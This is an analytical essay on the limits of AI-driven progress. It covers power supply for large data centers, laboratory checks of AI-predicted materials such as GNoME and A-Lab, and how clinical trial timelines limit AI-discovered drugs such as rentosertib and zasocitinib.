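Generating power on site lets a company open before its grid connection is ready. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, reports in its white paper *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) that Colossus ran partly on gas generators while it waited for 300 megawatts from the grid. Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world* describes seven 35-megawatt gas turbines at Colossus 2. Together they supply 245 megawatts, perhaps a fifth of what the site now needs at full load, so seven such turbines could only have covered an early phase. Gas generators also pollute the air nearby, and those in Memphis led to a legal fight over permits. If many companies generate their own power this way, they will also have to wait for the same turbine makers.

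Batteries can power a site through a hot evening, but they cost too much to cover a week without wind or sun. Running a gigawatt site for four hours takes 4 gigawatt-hours, and at the average 2026 price of $117 per kilowatt-hour, the battery packs would cost about $470 million. That is about 1% of the cost of a $40 billion campus, though installation and power electronics would add to it. Enough packs for a hundred hours would cost nearly $12 billion.

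Reducing demand can be even cheaper. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25% over the year. That equals switching off completely for 22 hours, though users would actually make smaller cuts over more hours. A data center can do this by pausing a training run, moving work to another region or switching to batteries. The researchers compared supply with demand but didn't check whether particular lines could carry the power, so some users would still need grid upgrades.

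Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* also argues for flexible data centers. The main obstacle is the rules for connecting to the grid. Gillett points out that grid operators assess new connections under rigid conditions and give no credit to projects willing to cover their own power needs for short periods. Companies have little reason to leave expensive chips idle if doing so doesn't get them connected sooner.

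Developers can also split a training run between sites, so that no single place has to supply all the power. EPRI expects the largest training runs to need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, well above any site in Epoch AI's list. Companies have already synchronised training between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they try a run on that scale.

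### Idle chips and stalled projects

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. Others took this as proof that the industry had bought far more chips than it could power.

A fast-growing chip industry will have many chips that aren't running yet. If the total sold triples every year, chips sold in the latest three months make up 24% of all those ever sold, and those from the latest six months make up 42%. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installing a chip takes one or two quarters, between 12 and 16 million of them would have been running by then. Millions of chips could therefore be in transit or in half-finished racks even with no shortage of power.

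Installation times are better evidence. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 this delay had fallen to weeks. A general shortage of powered buildings would have lengthened it. But CoreWeave is only one company, and Nadella's complaint may have been accurate for Microsoft.

The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, which shows that working chips were scarce. But the price would have risen whether factories were making too few chips or companies couldn't plug in the ones they had, so rental prices can't show which caused the shortage.

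Claims of stalled projects are better supported. Goldman counted 86 projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026. But it linked 76 of them directly to local opposition, so they are poor evidence that the country is running out of power. They are also of little use for judging the largest sites, because many projects fail before construction begins and Epoch AI tracks planned sites only after construction has started.

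Epoch AI's forecasts are a better test of those. In November 2025 it expected five sites to pass a gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. By November 2026, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had clearly passed a gigawatt, and Abilene was at about that level. The other two, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, ranked below Abilene and so probably had no more than a gigawatt each. Colossus 2 was due to reach a gigawatt in February, but in April it had only 560,000 H100-equivalents, little more than a third of its November total.

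The biggest AI data center projects are running months late, as large construction projects usually do, but few have stopped. Stargate, often the example in stories about stalled construction, had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, out of more than 9 planned by 2029. But satellite images and permits showed active construction at six other US sites, most of which had broken ground within the previous year, and by November Abilene alone had 824 megawatts of IT power.

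## Laboratory tests of AI in materials discovery

New materials could ease several limits on AI hardware and on the machines that AI might control. Lighter electrodes would extend the range of battery-powered machines, and an electrical insulator that conducts heat well would let chipmakers stack memory on top of logic, shortening the wires where chips lose much of their energy. Software now proposes hundreds of thousands of candidate compounds, but laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of them, with results much more modest than the first announcements suggested.

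### From a predicted crystal to a product

To predict whether a crystal will be stable, chemists estimate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations for its electrons, and compare it with the energies of competing compounds. If no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy, the crystal lies on the "convex hull" and should be stable, at least at absolute zero. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical error of these energies at tens of millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable.

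Furnaces run far above absolute zero, where entropy favors disorder. If two elements, in equal amounts, can swap places in a crystal, a random arrangement has an extra entropy of k ln 2 per shared site. This lowers its free energy by kT ln 2, the same expression as the Landauer limit and for the same reason. At 1,000 °C, the reduction is 76 meV per shared site. The elements will tend to mix unless ordering them lowers the crystal's energy by more than that.

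Chemists usually make the compound by heating mixed powders until atoms diffuse from one grain into another. The time this takes is roughly L²/D, where L is the distance and D measures how readily the atoms move. With D at an illustrative 10⁻¹⁷ square metres per second, atoms take 29 days to cross a five-micrometre grain but only 28 hours to cross a one-micrometre grain. Raising the furnace from 1,000 to 1,100 °C also makes diffusion about five times as fast if an atom needs 2.5 electronvolts to hop to the next site. But too much heat can melt the sample, boil off an ingredient or destroy the atomic order the chemist wanted.

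Chemists identify the product by X-ray diffraction, comparing its pattern of reflections with patterns calculated for candidate structures. The scan takes minutes, but the pattern can be ambiguous. Iron and cobalt, for example, differ by one electron and scatter X-rays almost identically. In two iron-cobalt alloys that Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) made for *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, the reflections that would reveal an ordered arrangement are at most 0.04% as strong as the brightest one. Property tests need purer samples than identification does, because traces of an impurity can dominate how a material conducts electricity, and each attempt at a purer sample can require another round in the furnace.

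The square law also applies to heat when production is scaled up. Heat takes a hundred times as long to reach the middle of a batch that is ten times as wide, so a recipe that works for a few grams can leave a drum of powder half reacted. Manufacturers then have to redesign the process, often around cheaper and less pure ingredients.

Finally, the manufacturer qualifies the material by showing that it will last. Few companies can wait ten years for a result, so they heat the material to make it age faster. If the ageing reaction has an activation energy of 0.6 electronvolts, it runs 4.3 times as fast at 45 °C as at 25 °C, so a 2.3-year test at 45 °C simulates ten years at 25 °C. If the activation energy is actually 0.5 electronvolts, the same test simulates less than eight years. Hotter tests are quicker but may trigger reactions that would never occur in normal use.

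### GNoME's predictions

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals, found with GNoME, a neural network that estimates a crystal's energy much faster than density functional theory (DFT) can. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. They generated more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals. In each round, they used GNoME to pick the candidates most likely to be stable, checked the picks with DFT, and trained GNoME on the results. DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the picks at first and more than 80% after six rounds.

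Many of the 2.2 million structures were unstable relative to others in the set, which left 381,000 on the updated hull, compared with 48,000 stable crystals in earlier databases. All the stability assessments used DFT, so the 80% hit rate measures how well the network agreed with another calculation. The laboratory evidence consisted of 736 structures that other researchers had made independently. Those matches show that GNoME can find real compounds, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody counted the failed attempts.

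In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" that the list they examined held compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once. More than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list, contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. They also picked ten entries at random, and each matched the structure of a crystal that chemists had already reported.

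The most common fault was false order, which means assigning elements to separate sites in a crystal when they would really mix. GNoME's list includes a compound with terbium and samarium on separate sites, although the two ions have the same charge and nearly the same size and would almost certainly mix in a furnace. Johannes Margraf and colleagues trained a model on measured crystals instead of calculated ones and used it to estimate that 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered in reality, according to a 2025 feature in Nature.

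In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind said that it stood by all the paper's claims and had intended GNoME to reuse known structures with different elements. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the paper's lead authors, accepted in Nature that many of the predicted crystals would prove disordered, but said GNoME pointed to compounds worth investigating. DeepMind also cited several previously unknown caesium compounds that chemists had made with GNoME's guidance. Even Cheetham and Seshadri judged the predicted compositions credible overall. GNoME therefore looks useful as a guide to which combinations of elements to try, but its 381,000 entries are a poor measure of how many new materials it has found.

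### A-Lab's 17 days

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, published its first results on the same day as GNoME. The lab tried to make compounds that DFT had predicted to be stable or nearly so. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software interpreted the X-ray patterns. If the target made up less than half of the product, a planning algorithm chose a new recipe based on which pairs of compounds had reacted in earlier attempts. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% produced their target. The planning algorithm improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had yielded nothing from the model's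 recipes.

Furnace time probably limited A-Lab's output. Mixing took 9 minutes and an X-ray scan took 8, but heating a sample to 1,000 °C and holding it there for the standard four hours took about seven hours, plus cooling. A-Lab had four furnaces, each with room for eight samples, and it heated the samples from a target compound's first recipes together. If a typical load held five samples, each furnace ran about once a day. More furnaces would have increased output without reducing the time needed to make each compound.

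A-Lab failed to make 17 targets, 11 of them because the reactions were slow and four hours was often too short. Two more targets formed when researchers reground some of the products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the 41 compounds and the two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds that A-Lab's software had misidentified as the predicted ordered ones. Others were mixtures of known compounds, or had been correctly identified but were already in the literature.

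In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. Reviewers checked the reanalysis, which confirmed 36 compounds and left four inconclusive. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, told Nature that researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

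A-Lab made 63% of its targets by Ceder's standard, without being given a recipe for any of them, but discovered nothing by the critics' standard. Much of the dispute is over these standards, although the two groups also interpret some of the X-ray patterns differently. No human chemists worked on the same targets, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster the robots were.

### Later tests of predicted compounds

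Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, generates crystals to match a user-specified property. As a demonstration, the team made one of its proposals, a very hard oxide of tantalum and chromium, and obtained a disordered version. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that this version had the same structure as a compound first reported in 1971 and included in MatterGen's training data. MatterGen's exact ratio of tantalum to chromium had never been reported, but it belongs to a known series in which the ratio varies continuously. The 1971 compound also resists compression slightly better, at 181 gigapascals against 169.

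Di Gianluca and colleagues ran a broader test, trying to make 34 compounds that are listed as stable or nearly stable in three large databases. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, which took at most a few minutes, and kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to settle into order. Eight targets formed the predicted structure or a close alternative, but chemists had already reported three of them. By the strictest count, only three were new, and each contains platinum. Ten targets formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones.

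Groups led by Gautier, Narayan and Prein had run similar tests, with very different results.

| Test | Targets | Formed | Not previously reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | 57 | 36, counting disordered versions | none, according to the critics |
| Gautier, one family of compounds | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan, sulphides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein, database targets | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues, database targets | 34 | 8 | 3 |

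Gautier's group chose a family of compounds that chemists understand well, and its purest products were stable by at least 130 meV per atom. That is about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in the 34-compound test. Errors in DFT and the effects of disorder are unlikely to change the outcome when margins are that large. Smaller margins are much less reliable. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable in one and unstable in another.

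The 34-compound test also suggests a way to choose better targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues applied three filters: a low predicted chance of disorder, a position below the hull in one of the databases, and a structure that would not distort spontaneously. Eleven targets passed all three, and eight of those formed. None of the other 23 targets formed. Machine-learning models supplied the first and third filters, so better software can improve the predictions. But the researchers chose the filters after seeing the results, so only a test on new compounds can show whether the 73% success rate will hold.

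### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, works fastest with materials that form quickly from liquids. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, whose robots made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals while searching for the brightest and purest colour at six wavelengths. The paper also reports that Rainbow scaled up its synthesis 30-fold. According to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, another system can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as plastic solar cells, in a working day. That is about ten times the number of recipes A-Lab tries in a day, although a device and a furnace recipe aren't equivalent. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) lists high temperatures and multi-step processing among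 the main obstacles to automating more of the field.

Choosing experiments well can matter more than running many of them. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose the conditions for growing thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The model tested conditions it predicted would fail as well as those it predicted would work. After 18 experiments, it had found that the best films grow only between 650 and 690 °C. The result comes from a single campaign on a well-studied material.

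Searches for new materials have a much lower success rate. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes 352 samples made in a system for compounds that react with air. The goal was a lithium compound with a particular crystal structure that also conducts ions well, as a solid battery electrolyte must. The success rate rose fourfold, from one of the first 75 samples that the AI proposed (1.33%) to four of the last 75 (5.33%), but if five successes were split at random between two batches of 75, the later batch would get at least four about 18% of the time.

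Comparisons with human researchers are mostly anecdotal. *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026) reports that Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University asked an AI for settings to grow a two-dimensional semiconductor. The crystals grew on the first attempt, whereas students had expected months of trial and error. Nobody tested how long the students would have taken without the AI, and they might also have been lucky. Wang's group also found that published recipes often depend on one laboratory's equipment and habits, so they gave the AI details of their own furnace.

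A study that appeared to provide the missing comparison on a large scale is not usable evidence, because MIT has said it has no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper, released in late 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described an AI tool at a company with 1,018 materials scientists. It claimed that those who received the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025 and asked for its withdrawal, but people still quote the figures.

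### Removing the bottleneck or moving it

Optimists can argue that most of the failures in these tests are fixable. Software can learn to predict disorder, the main cause. Robots can grind and reheat a sample as well as a person can, and A-Lab's slow reactions needed little more than that. If simulations also become good enough to replace many property tests, laboratories will waste far less time on compounds that won't work.

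AI agents can already do some of this filtering. Pires and colleagues connected Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to a database of about 15 million DFT calculations and asked it for a new solar-cell material made from cheap, non-toxic elements. Its first choice was a compound of strontium, tin and sulphur. The agent rejected it after calculating that the best synthesis would release only 6 meV per atom, too little to stop strontium and tin from mixing at furnace temperatures. It then wrote a synthesis plan for its final choice, a phosphide of strontium and zinc that chemists had made once, in 2011. The search took 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

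The same paper also supports the opposite case, arguing that databases have "moved the slow step" from listing stable compounds to deciding which are real and how to make them. An agent can now help with those decisions, but confirming that a synthesis works still requires a laboratory and often takes weeks. Recipes are also harder to predict than stability. The researchers ranked possible reactions by the energy they release, and the ranking did worse than chance at identifying the ingredients chemists use. This is because the most energetic reactions involve substances that nobody handles in air.

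Current AI models also do worst at synthesis in *Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark from Discovered Materials, a company looking for heat-conducting insulators for stacked chips. The seven models tested found between 1.3 and 4 new materials per run by calculation, but only one material across all seven had a plausible synthesis route. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that unless researchers combine AI with chemical knowledge, it will keep failing because data are scarce and synthesis is complex.

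Laboratory experiments provide good evidence about prediction, synthesis and identification, but little about scale-up and qualification. None of these papers follows a newly predicted compound into commercial production. Rainbow's 30-fold scale-up comes closest, but its nanocrystals belong to a family that chemists already knew.

By Amdahl's law, the later steps limit how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose a material takes one year to choose, two to make and measure in the laboratory, two to scale up and three to qualify. If AI makes the choice instantly and halves the laboratory work, the total falls from eight years to six, and the project is only a third faster. Speeding up the laboratory work further could save at most one more year.

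This assumes that the chosen material succeeds. If only one candidate in five passes scale-up and qualification, and a company tries them one at a time, those two steps take 25 years on average. Predictions that raised the odds to one in two would cut that to 10 years, even if each test took just as long. The company could also test several candidates at once, at a higher cost. AI might therefore speed up the slow steps most by helping companies avoid failures. It would have to predict how a material ages and how it behaves in a large batch, which a stability calculation at absolute zero doesn't show.

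## Clinical trials and the time biology takes

Doctors can't speed up a disease in a patient the way battery makers can age a battery faster by warming it. A disease that scars the lungs over several years therefore takes a long time to study, and so does a drug that prevents broken bones, because researchers have to wait for bones to break. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the median time a drug spends in human trials at 8.3 years, out of the 10 to 15 years from choosing a biological target to approval. Software that designs a molecule in days shortens only the beginning of that process.

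### Why testing takes so long

Drug developers start with cells and animals. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day at best, so growing a million cells from one takes about three weeks. The standard test of whether a medicine for long-term use causes cancer in rats lasts two years, most of a rat's life.

Trials in people follow in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists typical sizes and lengths from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

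| Phase | Main question | People | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | several months |
| II | Does it seem to work? | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years |
| III | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years |

These lengths leave out the gaps between phases, when companies analyse results, raise money, make more of the drug and find hospitals to run the next trial.

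How long a drug stays in the body partly determines how quickly it can be tested. The American company Generate:Biomedicines used AI to optimise GB-0895, an asthma antibody that patients need only every six months because it stays in the body so long. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), the body takes about 89 days to clear half of it. A drug needs roughly five such half-lives to reach a steady level under regular dosing, or to disappear after the last dose, which for GB-0895 means nearly 15 months.

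Only about 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I are approved, and the failures add far more time than any single delay. A molecule can bind its target perfectly and still fail to treat the disease, because the target mattered less than biologists thought or the body compensates through another pathway.

### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall overall. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

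Research tools improved greatly over the same period. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Testing a library of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper. Yet drugs were more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s.

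The decline stopped around 2010, according to a 2020 paper that Scannell co-wrote, though research remains far less efficient than it was in the 1950s. Part of the reason is that a new drug has to compete with every good older one, many of them now cheap, so companies gain less from finding it even if it is no harder to find. But this competition doesn't explain why drugs fail more often.

### Predictive validity

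Scannell and Bosley argue that the quality of laboratory tests matters more than the number of drug candidates tested. In their model, each candidate has a score for its laboratory result, Y, and a score for how well it would do in patients, R. The correlation between the two, ρ, is the test's predictive validity, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

A company takes a candidate forward if Y passes a threshold y, and the candidate is a real drug if R passes a threshold r. The chance that a chosen candidate is a real drug is therefore

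P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) ÷ P(Y ≥ y)

Suppose that one candidate in a hundred would work in patients and that both scores follow a normal distribution. The formula then gives these chances of having picked a real drug:

| Predictive validity, ρ | Taking the top 1 in 1,000 | Taking the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |

Scannell and Bosley found that, across much of the range they explored, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates, although many people in the industry would consider such a change too small to notice. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5, for example, helps slightly more than the tenfold increase in testing. When the correlation is only 0.1, testing ten times as many candidates achieves almost nothing.

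Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of their examples, screening with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 yields one real drug for every 14 candidates. Screening with three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, yields one for every 70, and the candidates that pass are less likely to be real drugs.

This suggests an explanation for Eroom's law. When an animal predicts human results well, companies use it to find good drugs, the disease becomes treatable, and researchers move on to diseases with worse animal models. Scannell and Bosley present this as a hypothesis. Their calculation shows that a modest fall in predictive validity could have cancelled out huge gains in speed, but it can't show that this happened, because hardly anyone has measured predictive validity.

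AI software that proposes more molecules moves a company to the right in the table, while software that predicts what a molecule will do in a person moves it down. Predictive software is more valuable when existing tests are poor, but it is also harder to build because it needs data from people.

### Counting AI-discovered drugs

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) is the first count of how such drugs fare. It examined the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies founded around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the numbers used to calculate the percentages.

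| Phase | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 29% to 40% |

The intervals, calculated from the numbers of drugs, are too wide to conclude much about Phase II. Four successes in ten is compatible with AI having doubled the success rate, lowered it or made no difference. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* describes an analysis by the data firm PitchBook that compares the 40% favourably with an industry average of 29%. But even if the true rate were 29%, ten trials would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

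The Phase I result is stronger, but the size of the advantage depends on the comparison. The FDA says about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, and the advantage over that figure would be much smaller than the advantage over the historical range in the table. The choice of projects may also explain some of the advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whether or not AI designs the molecule.

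As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body tolerates it and how quickly the body removes it. Phase II tests whether hitting the target helps patients. Chemists have large amounts of data on the properties tested in Phase I and much less on whether hitting a target helps patients.

Any count of "AI-discovered" drugs and vaccines is hard to interpret because the label covers different uses of AI. Jayatunga and colleagues included molecules and vaccines that AI had found, old drugs for which AI had suggested new uses, and ordinary molecules aimed at targets that AI had picked. Success in one of these categories is weak evidence about the others.

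Newer counts are larger but measure much the same things. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference abstract by Haque and Sai-Palm, found 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025. Sixty had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II, though completing a trial doesn't mean the drug worked. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, mentions another tracker that uses its own classification and counts more than 173 programmes in trials.

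IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials and sells data about them, checked AI involvement in each programme instead of relying on what companies said. It found that drugs developed with AI succeeded in Phase II about as often as comparable drugs. IQVIA reasonably counts this in AI's favour, because if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. But the group was small, too few drugs had passed through Phase III to analyse, and success rates across the industry hadn't changed from the year before.

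### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has the best claim to being called an AI-discovered drug. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a candidate ready for safety testing took about 18 months. Insilico then tested the drug in 78 healthy volunteers.

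*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase IIa trial, which divided 71 patients in China about equally among three doses and a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

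That result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the gain on the highest dose runs from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres, and lung-testing standards allow two good readings from the same patient to differ by up to 150 millilitres. Only 67% of the highest-dose group completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, and seven patients stopped because of liver problems. If patients who were getting worse were more likely to drop out, the average could overstate the benefit, depending on how the analysis handled missing readings.

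In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in the Phase III trial had received a dose. About 320 patients at 47 centers in China will each receive either the drug or a placebo for a year. The trial registry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

Only one of those three years is unavoidable under the trial's design. The centers must enrol everyone by about October 2028 so that the last patient can finish a year of treatment by October 2029. Each center will therefore recruit about seven patients in two years, or one every three and a half months. Treatment takes a year because the disease progresses slowly, and most of the remaining time is needed because patients are hard to find.

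*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* dates the start of rentosertib's Phase I trial to 2022, about 30 months after AI identified the drug's target. If the registry's estimate holds, rentosertib will have been in human trials for more than seven years when its Phase III results arrive. AI sped up the work before the trials, but the trials themselves have taken about as long as any other drug's.

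### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is closer to approval, but it is less clearly an AI drug. It is a pill for psoriasis that blocks an immune protein called TYK2. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The Japanese company Takeda has applied for US approval. The FDA accepted the application for priority review and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

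As of 18 November 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Some people will call zasocitinib the first if the FDA approves it. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but biologists already knew the target. Nimbus's head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

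Psoriasis also shows how much the disease affects the speed of a trial. Doctors can see the skin clear within months, and the difference between 70% and 12% is so large that about ten patients in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Phase III trials enrol far more people because they also look for uncommon side effects, which take many patients to find however well the drug works. A trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

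### Drugs that failed

The first drug designed with AI to enter human trials, DSP-1181, began Phase I in January 2020 as a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its designer, Exscientia, and the Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon had needed less than a year for early research that usually takes about four and a half years. Sumitomo abandoned the drug two years later because it failed to meet the study's criteria.

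Later failures were mostly due to the biology, as expected from the Phase I and Phase II figures. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 was safe in 91 adults but did not relieve itching or inflammation. Verge Genomics tested a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, aimed at a target that AI had identified. A marker of nerve damage in patients' blood rose when it should have fallen. Recursion's REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, looked promising at first, when lesions shrank in half of the patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. Recursion dropped it in 2025 after the early sign of efficacy did not hold up, according to Santoro (2026).

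Some molecules designed by computer simulation have also been dangerous. Schrödinger stopped developing its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in 2025 after two patients died from the treatment in a Phase I trial.

### Proteins designed by a general-purpose AI

Designing a molecule that binds a target is becoming easier still. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature.

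An 11% hit rate is already enough for most purposes. If each design has the same independent chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. Raising the rate to 50% would save some laboratory work but very little time in a ten-year project. The protein still has to reach the right tissue and last long enough there without provoking the immune system, and its target has to matter to the disease.

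### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four before human trials and six in them. If AI cuts the first four years to one, the drug takes seven years. If AI cuts them to nothing, the drug still takes six, and by Amdahl's law, speeding up the work before trials cannot reduce the total any further.

An industry study of trials from 2011 to 2020 found that 52% of drugs in Phase I passed, as did 29% of those in Phase II and 58% of those in Phase III. Of the drugs that passed Phase III, 91% then won approval. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 7.9%.

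| Change | Years per drug | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| Preclinical work takes one year | 7 | 8 |
| Preclinical work takes no time | 6 | 8 |
| Phase I success rises from 52% to 88% | 10 | 13 |
| Phase II success doubles to 58% | 10 | 16 |

If the Phase II success rate doubled and the other rates did not change, the same number of trial programmes would produce twice as many approvals. Companies would need to start about six programmes for each approval instead of 13. That would save a great deal of money and spare many patients useless treatment, but each successful drug would still take ten years.

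The Phase I row uses the rate that Jayatunga and colleagues found. Santoro reports that their firm, Boston Consulting Group, estimated a similar gain, with the share of drugs reaching the market rising from 5–10% to 9–18%. Santoro objects that the whole gain comes in the cheapest phase. Phase I costs about $4 million on average, compared with $13 million for Phase II and at least $20 million for Phase III. If more drugs survive Phase I and the same share fail in Phase II, companies will pay for more failed Phase II trials as well as more successful ones.

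### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei accepts that experiments take time but still predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He starts from the premise that a few discoveries drive most progress, mainly general tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year and that together these discoveries account for more than half of all progress.

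Amodei argues that talent limits these discoveries more than equipment or waiting does. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Others began as small, poorly funded projects. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at once, and Amodei guesses that the rate could rise at least tenfold.

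Amodei rejects faster predictions for the same reason. Researchers have to repeat some experiments in sequence to learn things they can't deduce, so a hundred years of progress in one year would require too many experiments to work the first time.

The evidence from past discoveries is suggestive but biased by hindsight. Researchers in the 1980s had no easy way to tell CRISPR apart from thousands of other bacterial curiosities that led nowhere and are now largely forgotten. It looks like an obvious opportunity today because we know it works. Famous scientists may also make repeated discoveries partly because success brings them money, students and equipment.

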